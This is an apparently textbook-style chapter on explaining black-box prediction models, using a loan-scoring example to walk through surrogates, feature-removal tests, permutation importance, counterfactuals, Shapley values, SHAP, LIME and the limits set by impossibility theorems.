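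A surrogate with high fidelity can still hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applicants had recently moved but had neither a missed payment nor high debt, and the black box refused them too. The surrogate in the table's last row would still have 99% fidelity without mentioning addresses. A dishonest lender could choose this surrogate over one that revealed the problem, and Ferry and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions can manipulate such explanations. An auditor should use a surrogate to get ideas about the black box, then test them on the black box directly.

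If a surrogate agrees with the black box on nearly every case, the lender should consider letting the surrogate make the decisions. With 95% fidelity, 5% of the decisions would change, but every explanation would describe the model that made the decision. The lender can compare both models on past loans to see whether the surrogate's decisions would be worse.

### Building a readable model with a language model's help

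A language model can also help to build a readable model. The lender might describe its records to a language model and ask which facts could predict default. The answer might include a missed payment in the last 12 months, or debts of more than half a year's income. The developer would turn the useful suggestions into exact definitions and use RiskSLIM or a similar program to make a scorecard from them. The lender would then use only the scorecard to make decisions.

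The language model's reasons for suggesting those facts stay opaque, but they don't affect the explanation. If an applicant loses points for a missed payment, that is the real reason for her score, whatever the source of that item. If the language model suggests an unsuitable item, such as a recent change of address, the auditor can see it on the card and have it removed.

An omission is harder to spot, because a fact that the language model never suggested won't appear on the card. The lender can look for signs of an omission by training a black box on the full records. If the black box is clearly more accurate, the card may be missing a useful fact, or its form may be too simple.

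The language model is harder to leave out when the input is text. According to *Gated Concept Adapters*, text classifiers with concept bottlenecks often use concepts that a language model proposed or refined. If one of the concepts is whether a letter sounds evasive, every new letter has to be judged. If a credit officer does this, the card still uses facts that people supplied. If the language model does it, the lender has built a staged system with a black box as its first step. The lender can tell which system it has by switching off the language model and seeing whether it can still decide the next application.

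## Changing inputs to see what a prediction depends on

A lender that uses a black-box model for some decisions can still find out what those decisions depend on by changing details in the applications and comparing the model's outputs.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) showed that 26 published methods all explain a model by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure and how they summarise the results, and each combination of these choices answers a different question. For example, the lender could change "missed payment" from yes to no, or replace it with another applicant's answer. It could then measure one applicant's risk or count the mistakes across all applicants.

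| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Change one feature of one case | How much does this prediction depend on this fact? |
| Cover part of an image | Which part of the picture does this prediction depend on? |
| Shuffle one column of the data | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? |
| Plot the average response | How do predictions change as this feature changes? |
| Search for the nearest counterfactual | What is the least that would have to change to reverse this decision? |
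| Compute Shapley values | How much of this prediction should we credit to each feature? |
| Fit a local model (LIME) | Which features matter most among cases like this one? |

### Changing one feature

The simplest test measures

effect = prediction for the real case − prediction with one feature changed

The refused applicant has a missed payment, high debt and a recent move, and her risk is 0.60.

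| Change | New risk | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Low debt | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| No recent move | 0.60 | 0 |

These effects add up to 0.80, but her risk is only 0.55 higher than the 0.05 of someone with neither problem, so they are not shares of her risk. The loan formula adds 0.25 only when both problems are present. Removing either problem therefore removes the whole 0.25, and the sum counts it twice. If the lender instead started with a person who had neither problem and added each problem separately, the effects would be 0.20 and 0.10, and their sum, 0.30, would leave out the 0.25.

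Changing one feature at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment or high debt. It would still refuse an applicant with both problems if either one were removed, so the test would suggest that neither mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran into this problem when they tried to find the words that decision trees used to classify product reviews. Removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. Changing several features together would help, but thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

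### Covering part of an image

One pixel rarely affects how a network classifies a photograph, so testers change a whole patch. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how researchers moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. For each position, they could then work out

drop = probability of the right category for the whole image − probability with the patch covered

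The test checked whether the network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, so the network was using the dog and not just the background. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the network's most likely label was "tennis ball".

The same test can show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer from an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. If covering the mark lowers the predicted probability of cancer and covering the lesion doesn't, doctors shouldn't rely on the model.

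The tester has to choose the size of the square and how far to move it each time. A 32-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time takes 625 positions to cover a 224-by-224-pixel image. A smaller square gives a more detailed map, but it may hide too little of the face to affect the prediction.

The researchers also compared the results with the network's internal signals. In a photograph of a car, the strongest signal in one layer came from some text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal signal is therefore not enough to show that the prediction depends on it.

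### Shuffling a column

A lender that wants to know how much its model relies on a feature overall can use permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. It takes past cases with known outcomes and follows these steps:

1. Count the model's mistakes.
2. Shuffle one column, such as missed payments, so that each applicant gets a random applicant's answer, and leave everything else alone.
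3. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results, since any one shuffle may be unusual.

Shuffling keeps the number of people with a missed payment the same but breaks the link between missed payments and defaults. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the model's reliance on the feature as

reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

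A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. Reliance can be below 1 if the model uses the feature the wrong way round, for example by treating missed payments as a good sign.

If the loan model's predicted risks are right, its reliance on each feature is:

| Shuffled column | Wrong decisions per 1,000, on average | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117.5 | – |
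| Missed payment | 153.5 | 1.31 |
| High debt | 143.75 | 1.22 |
| Change of address | 117.5 | 1.00 |

These figures describe the model as a whole, so they can hide a feature that matters a lot to a few people. If a model refused 10 applicants in 1,000 because they had moved, shuffling the column that records moves would barely change the error, so the auditor would still need to test individual cases.

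They also describe only one model. The rule "grant everyone" is 1 percentage point less accurate than the lender's model, and its reliance on missed payments is 1 because it ignores them. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models whose accuracy is close to the best, which are called a Rashomon set. With the 4-point tolerance used earlier, the set contains only these two rules, and the range for missed payments is 1 to 1.31. Missed payments help to predict default, but a lender could ignore them and lose little accuracy.

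Fisher and colleagues used this method to study COMPAS, the secret American tool for scoring defendants. They couldn't run the tool on changed inputs, so they measured how much models that reproduced its scores fairly accurately could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did. COMPAS may still use them to a smaller extent.

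### Plotting the average response

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predictions. A partial dependence plot does. To make one, the lender gives every applicant the same value of a feature, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each value. For feature j and value v, the height of the plot is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

Here n is the number of applicants, f is the model, and the sum runs over all applicants. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so the lender can apply it to new applications as well as old loans.

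If the lender records a missed payment for all 1,000 applicants, the 750 with low debt have a risk of 0.25 and the 250 with high debt have a risk of 0.60, so the average is 0.3375. With no missed payments, the average is 0.075, so the plot rises by 0.2625. The same calculation gives a rise of 0.15 for high debt and a flat line for a change of address.

The rise of 0.2625 averages the 0.20 rise for people with low debt and the 0.45 rise for people with high debt, so it is not accurate for anyone. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) presented individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each person without averaging them. For the loan model, the lines would fall into two groups with different slopes, so the lender could see that the effect of a missed payment depends on another input.

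The individual lines matter most when a feature has opposite effects on different applicants. If it raised the risk by 0.10 for half of them and lowered it by 0.10 for the other half, the average line would be flat, and a reader might conclude that the model ignored the feature.

### Searching for the smallest change that reverses a decision

The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals, because removing either problem would bring her risk below the lender's limit of 0.30. Removing both would also work, but it isn't necessary.

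With three yes/no features, the lender can find these by trying every combination. When features can take many values, it needs a search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the changed case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the changed case, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between x and x′. The program raises λ, the weight on reaching y′, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

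The distance determines which change counts as the smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies. It is the median distance between people's values and the overall median. Suppose a more detailed model recorded debt in pounds, with a MAD of £2,000, and the time since the last missed payment, with a MAD of 6 months. Cutting debt by £3,000 would have a distance of 1.5, and waiting another 12 months would have a distance of 2. If either would get her the loan, the program would suggest cutting the debt. The formula needs adjusting for yes/no features, because the MAD is 0 for any fact that fewer than half of people share, and the program can't divide by it.

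Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from each student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. When they used a squared distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. It also gave race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, meaningless values such as 0.3. They fixed the race values by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the nearer result. With the MAD distance, the search kept earlier grades the same and mainly changed the exam score. One student, for example, needed a score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

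For the two black students, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, although the same network made their predictions. So a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores that feature.

A single counterfactual may also be of no use to the applicant if it depends on something she can't change, such as a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, which the program can find by starting the search from different random points. The lender could also restrict the search to features that applicants can change.

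Counterfactuals are less suitable for images. The smallest change that alters a network's output is often too faint to notice and useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues thought the method needed more research before people could rely on it for images.

The opposite search finds a short list of conditions that always, or nearly always, keep the prediction the same, however the other features change. The textbook chapter *Explainability* calls this list an anchor. For the refused applicant, the anchor is a missed payment together with high debt.

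### Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

The applicant's risk is 0.55 higher than that of someone with neither problem. To divide this fairly between her missed payment and her debt, the lender has to decide how to split the 0.25 that arises only when both are present. Shapley values are one way to do this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

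The method starts with a base case, adds the applicant's features one at a time and credits each feature with the change it makes. The order matters, so the method tries every order and takes the average. Three features have six possible orders:

| Order | Credit to M | Credit to D | Credit to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, R | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| M, R, D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| R, M, D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
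| D, M, R | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D, R, M | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| R, D, M | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |

The averages add up to 0.55. A missed payment gets the 0.20 it adds alone, high debt gets the 0.10 it adds alone, and each gets half of the further 0.25 they add together.

The general formula groups together orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

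φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, p is the number of features, and S is a set of features that doesn't include i. The sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to them. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for this division because of three properties:

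- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the contributions add up to the prediction. Changing one feature at a time fails here, since 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.35 is 0.85 and not 0.60.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, its credit doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that no other way of adding up contributions has all three properties, but a rule that always adds M before D also has them, and it gives M 0.20 and D 0.35. Ruling it out takes a fourth property from the original theory, symmetry, which requires that two features that always add the same amount get the same credit. Lundberg and Lee considered symmetry redundant. Shapley values have it, and they also have what *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*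 (2024) lists as the dummy property, which gives 0 to a feature that never changes the output, such as R.

The loan formula adds the 0.25 only when both problems are present and doesn't assign it to either one, so splitting it equally is a convention about fairness.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people would divide credit in the same way. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 otherwise. For someone with both, the Shapley values are 1 each. Removing one symptom at a time gives −3 each, because the score rises from 2 to 5. This wrongly suggests that both symptoms lowered the score, when together they raised it from 0 to 2.

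In another task, three men shared a prize of $1 for each question that their top scorer got right. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so the prize was $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while measuring how much the prize falls when each man is removed in turn would account for only $1. The two tasks had 30 and 52 participants, whose answers agreed with Shapley values much more closely than with the other methods in the study. This is evidence that people find the division natural in very small examples, but not that Shapley values help anyone understand a real model, which the study didn't test.

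### The starting point and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), usually starts from the average prediction instead of a person with no problems. A missing feature then means one whose value we don't know, and v(S) is the average output given the features we do know. For the lender's 1,000 applicants, the values are:

| What we know about the applicant | Average predicted risk |
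|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1275 |
| She has a missed payment | 0.3375 |
| She has high debt | 0.24 |
| She has both | 0.60 |

The missed payment raises the risk by 0.21 if it comes before high debt in the calculation and by 0.36 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the mean, 0.285. The same method gives 0.1875 for high debt. The two values add up to 0.4725, which is how far her risk is above the average.

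The two pairs of values are equally correct. The first explains why her risk is higher than that of a person with neither problem, and the second explains why it is higher than the average applicant's. A lender that shows Shapley values to its staff should tell them which comparison it is using.

The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each feature can be in or out of a set, so p features form 2^p sets. At a million sets a second, 30 features would take about 18 minutes and 60 features would take over 36,000 years. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adds that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every model.

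Shapley values are simpler to calculate when the model is a weighted sum and the features are independent. A feature's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. On the first loan scorecard, a missed payment adds 2 points and 20% of applicants have one, so this applicant's missed payment has a Shapley value of 2 × (1 − 0.20), or 1.6 points above average.

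For other models, a program can try a random sample of orders and average the results. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs of the model for the same accuracy:

1. It picks a set of the applicant's features to keep.
2. It fills in the others with values from past applicants and averages the model's outputs.
3. It repeats this for many sets.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the averages, with one coefficient for each feature. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

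In the last step, a set that keeps s of the p features has the weight

(p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)]

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 30 features, a set of one feature has about 40 million times the weight of a set of 15. Very small and very large sets count most because they show most clearly what a single feature does. The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the program makes the weighted sum match those two outputs exactly. If the program could try every set, the coefficients would be the exact Shapley values.

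Several improvements to Kernel SHAP change how it chooses sets. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), the most effective is paired sampling, in which the program follows each set it picks with the opposite set, swapping which inputs it keeps and which it replaces. *PolySHAP* also cites a recent benchmark in which Kernel SHAP and the sampling of random orders were among the most accurate general methods.

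Two programs can both report "Shapley values" and give different results. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compared 24 algorithms in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* and distinguished two reasons for this. The algorithms remove features in different ways, and they estimate the result in different ways. More computing time reduces only the differences caused by estimation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that Kernel SHAP, by default, fills in missing features as if they were independent of the ones it keeps, which can create unrealistic applicants when features are correlated.

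### Fitting a simple model nearby with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate model around a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to explain a prediction in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by removing random parts of it. For text, the parts are words. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels, which the program turns grey.
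2. Record the black box's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that uses only a few of the parts, and show their coefficients as the explanation.

In the last step, the program minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f is the black box, g is the simple model and π(z) is the copy's weight. The program also limits g to a fixed number of parts, such as 10. The weight is

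π(z) = e^(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

This choice can change the explanation. Suppose we apply the method to the refused applicant and test every combination of her features once:

| Weight of a copy for each feature changed | Coefficient for M | Coefficient for D |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.325 | 0.225 |
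| Falls by half | 0.367 | 0.267 |
| Falls by nine tenths | 0.427 | 0.327 |

When every copy counts equally, the coefficients happen to match the Shapley values, because only two features interact. As LIME gives the closest copies more weight, the coefficients approach 0.45 and 0.35, the effects of removing one feature at a time. In the second row, the simple model predicts 0.572 for the applicant instead of 0.60, so LIME lacks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee criticised it for this. *Explainability* says that LIME's results are often unstable and that SHAP has largely replaced it.

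Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered. Each model used at most 10 words to classify a review, and on average LIME found more than 90% of the important ones. They also described two cases where LIME would fail. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out patches can't reveal the reason, since the tint is everywhere. And if the black box's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained, no weighted sum will describe it well.

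LIME can still reveal faults that don't show up in test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the irrelevant words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages.

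### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice this kind of fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

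The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had contributed to each prediction, and answered the same questions.

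| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and almost everyone identified the fault. But some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, because no group saw them again without explanations. The fault was also unusually easy to see. Snow fills a large part of a picture, and anyone can tell that it isn't part of a wolf. A student would have found it much harder to judge a highlighted patch of an x-ray.

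### Dependence in the model and causes in the world

If changing a feature changes a model's output, the output depends on that feature, at least in the case tested. This doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome in the world, or that the model is right to use it. The wolf classifier, for example, depended on snow, which doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf or a husky.

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model is a more dangerous example. Changing "asthma" from yes to no for one patient would have raised the predicted risk of death. The test would have been accurate about the model, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthma protects people would have been wrong.

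Wachter and colleagues make the same point about people's beliefs. Someone might trust a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn. If the stranger had a different star sign, that person would not trust them, so the star sign explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

The refused applicant's counterfactual therefore shows how she could change the lender's decision. If her brother lends her the money to clear the debt on her file, the model's estimate of her risk will fall from 0.60 to 0.25 and she will get the loan. But she will still owe just as much, and she may be no less likely to default. To find out whether reducing debt prevents defaults, the lender would have to change real borrowers' debts, for example by helping a randomly chosen half of them pay some off and then comparing the two groups' default rates.

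## Where input tests mislead and how to notice

An input test can mislead people about the model itself, not only about the world. Most errors about the model come from which altered cases the tester tries, what she compares them with and how many she samples.

### Cases that never occur

Suppose that in the lender's records everyone who missed a payment also changed address, and nobody else did. If the auditor shuffles the missed-payment column, about 320 of the 1,000 rows will show a missed payment or a change of address but not both. No applicant like that was in the training data, so the data doesn't determine what risk the model gives them.

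A second formula, with 0.50M − 0.30R in place of the lender's 0.20M, would fit these records equally well:

risk = 0.05 + 0.50M − 0.30R + 0.10D + 0.25MD

Yet the two models differ greatly in reliance, the error after shuffling divided by the error before:

| Shuffled column | Lender's formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.31 | 2.23 |
| Change of address | 1.00 | 1.51 |

The whole difference comes from applicants who don't exist. For example, the second formula gives a risk of −0.25 to someone who has moved but has neither a missed payment nor high debt.

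Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured this effect on artificial data. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how much each feature mattered. Five features had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly in linear models, random forests and neural networks. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was still correct in the linear models, but in the forests and neural networks those two ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

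The forests and networks went wrong because they had to extrapolate. Far from the data, a tree can only reuse averages from records that may differ greatly from the case being predicted, and a neural network's predictions there vary widely from one training run to the next.

The errors can be enormous. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model with pair terms to 506 records of Boston house prices. SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of $448,000 for one house, although the house was worth $8,800 and the model predicted $6,000. SHAP calculated that contribution using altered versions of the house, and for one of them the model predicted a price of about minus $1 million. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, because it averages prices from its training data and so can't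 predict a price outside their range.

A tester can notice this by plotting the model's predictions for altered and real cases side by side. If the altered cases produce many predictions that real cases never do, the scores are unreliable. A normal-looking plot is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, because a model can predict an ordinary risk for an applicant who could not exist.

One remedy, from Borgonovo and colleagues, is to put the features on a common scale, predict each one from the others, and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. In the Boston model, this cut the importance of a zoning measure from about 220 to 0.72. For plots that draw one line per person, Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each line that is realistic given that person's other features.

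Limited shuffling instead measures what a feature adds to the information in the others. If M and R always match, each can be inferred from the other, so limited shuffling changes nothing and both features get an importance of zero.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

Correlation causes a similar problem for Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. To leave a feature out, the program has to fill in its value using past applicants. If it uses only applicants who match the features it has kept, the results are conditional Shapley values. If it uses any past applicant, they are independent Shapley values.

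In the original loan data the choice makes no difference, because missed payments are equally common among people with high and low debt. It matters once moves and missed payments always go together. For the refused applicant, who has both problems and a recent move, the lender's formula gives:

| Feature | Conditional value | Independent value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.13 | 0.285 |
| High debt | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
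| Change of address | 0.13 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 0.4725, the amount by which her risk exceeds the average. The formula doesn't use R, but R gets as much credit as M in the conditional column because if we learn that someone has moved, we also learn that she has missed a payment. That raises her expected risk from 0.1275 to 0.3375.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent values. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into a model. Moves and missed payments may go together in life, but anyone can enter a 1 for one and a 0 for the other. To learn how an input affects the output, we should change only that input. Lundberg and Lee had treated the conditional version as the goal and the independent one as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the independent version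 is the right one.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that the choice between independent and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each imaginary applicant could then reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the independent values than when they followed the conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because their model is a weighted sum, and in a weighted sum a feature's independent value is exactly how much the prediction falls when that feature is reset to its average. But the experiment does show that applicants who follow conditional values here waste effort on features that the model doesn't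 use.

Conditional values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to rely on one gene from each group of similar ones, sometimes the wrong one. Conditional values divided credit among the genes in a group, so their ranking recovered more of the 40.

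Conditional values can also reveal that a model relies on a proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index credit because the model used related measurements such as waist size. An auditor could look for hidden dependence on race in the same way, although the researchers acknowledge that she could also just check which features are correlated with race.

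Each choice has a drawback, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Computing independent values means running the model on unrealistic cases, and computing conditional values requires a second model of how the features are related. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates of conditional values converge more slowly as the features become more correlated.

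The lender should use independent values for a refusal letter, because attributing 0.13 of the applicant's risk to the move would be unfaithful to the model. The lender should still check the model's answers on the unrealistic cases, although those cases do no harm with this formula because it ignores R.

### The reference case

The refused applicant's Shapley values changed with the starting point, but both versions blamed the same two problems. Her brother has a missed payment but low debt, and a risk of 0.25. His Shapley values show that the reference can change the whole explanation:

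| Reference | Its risk | His missed payment | His low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 0.05 | +0.20 | 0 |
| The average applicant | 0.1275 | +0.185 | −0.0625 |
| His sister | 0.60 | 0 | −0.35 |

His missed payment is the whole explanation in the top row but does not appear in the bottom row's explanation, because his sister has also missed a payment.

With images, it is harder to say what the reference should be. Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x and gives feature j the score

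(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average slope of the output with respect to feature j along the line

If the reference is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of 0, because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is 0, even if the network relies on a dark patch to recognise a tumour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common references, such as the average input, a random training case and a blurred copy of the image. The tester should repeat the calculation with two or three sensible references.

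### Random sampling

Most programs try only a random sample of altered cases, so two runs can give different scores. Take the refused applicant's Shapley values against someone with neither problem, which are 0.325 for the missed payment and 0.225 for high debt. In any one order, the missed payment gets either 0.20 or 0.45, with equal probability. The average over n random orders therefore has a 95% margin of error of about

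1.96 × 0.125 / √n

With 10 orders, the margin is about 0.08, and high debt would rank above the missed payment in roughly one run in 18. With 1,000 orders, the margin is under 0.01.

To check how much the scores depend on the random sample, the tester can run the program several times with different samples and compare the results. If two features keep swapping places, the tester needs a larger sample or should report them as tied. Stable scores can still be misleading, because repeating a test with the same unrealistic cases or unsuitable reference will give the same misleading answer every time.

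### When methods disagree

A tester who runs several methods on the same prediction will often get different rankings of its features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. With five features, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives a correlation of 0.5, and that swap would change the main reason given in a refusal letter.

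Two methods can disagree even when neither has failed. When moves and missed payments go together, conditional values rank the applicant's high debt above her missed payment, while independent values rank the missed payment higher. Both calculations are exact, but they measure different things, so more sampling would not make them agree, and averaging them would produce a number that measures neither.

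The lender should therefore choose a method that fits its question before seeing any results. Otherwise, it may pick the explanation it prefers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also warns that people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. If M and R always match, one training run may produce a model that uses M and the next a model that uses R. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and its author checked the proof by computer. In the loan example, a faithful ranking puts M above R for one model and R above M for the other, so it changes with retraining. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave M and R unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A lender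 that retrains its model every month could do this by reporting M and R as a single item.

### What theory rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a feature's positive score can be worthless as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, meaning that its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases. This differs from a complete ranking, which leaves no features unranked. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

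Suppose that an applicant owes £10,000, and that half of the reference borrowers owe £5,000 and half owe £15,000. Here are two possible models that use only debt:

| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| £9,000 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| £10,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| £11,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| £15,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In both models her risk is 0.30 and the average for the reference borrowers is 0.20, so any complete method gives her debt a score of 0.10. If she pays off £1,000, model A will grant her the loan, but model B will give her a higher risk. She can't tell from the score which model is assessing her.

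The theorem generalises this example. Imagine a user who looks at a feature's score and decides which of two behaviours the model has near this case, such as rising or falling. Her sensitivity is the probability that she recognises a falling model, and her specificity is the probability that she recognises a rising one, each for the model that is hardest for her. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

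Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values, with some of the reference cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for a feature with many separate values, but it doesn't cover yes/no features like those in the loan formula. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a different one further away. Neural networks usually have this flexibility, but purely linear models don't.

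The guarantee fails only in the worst case, so the methods might still work on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten neural networks on each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On tables, LIME and the slope of the output at the case itself sometimes did much better, because they depend only on nearby inputs. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, so these results are little evidence about tests that cover whole patches.

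Adding terms for combinations of features would make the scores more informative. The loan formula needs only one such term, for M and D together, but a model in which all thirty features interact could need over a billion. According to Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, Ulrike Luxburg concluded from this in a workshop talk that the guarantees hold for models so simple that they hardly need explaining.

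The theorem doesn't limit direct tests. One query is enough to show whether paying off £1,000 would get the applicant the loan, but broader questions take more. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any small change to a feature, up to a size of δ, would move the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability of at least

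1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

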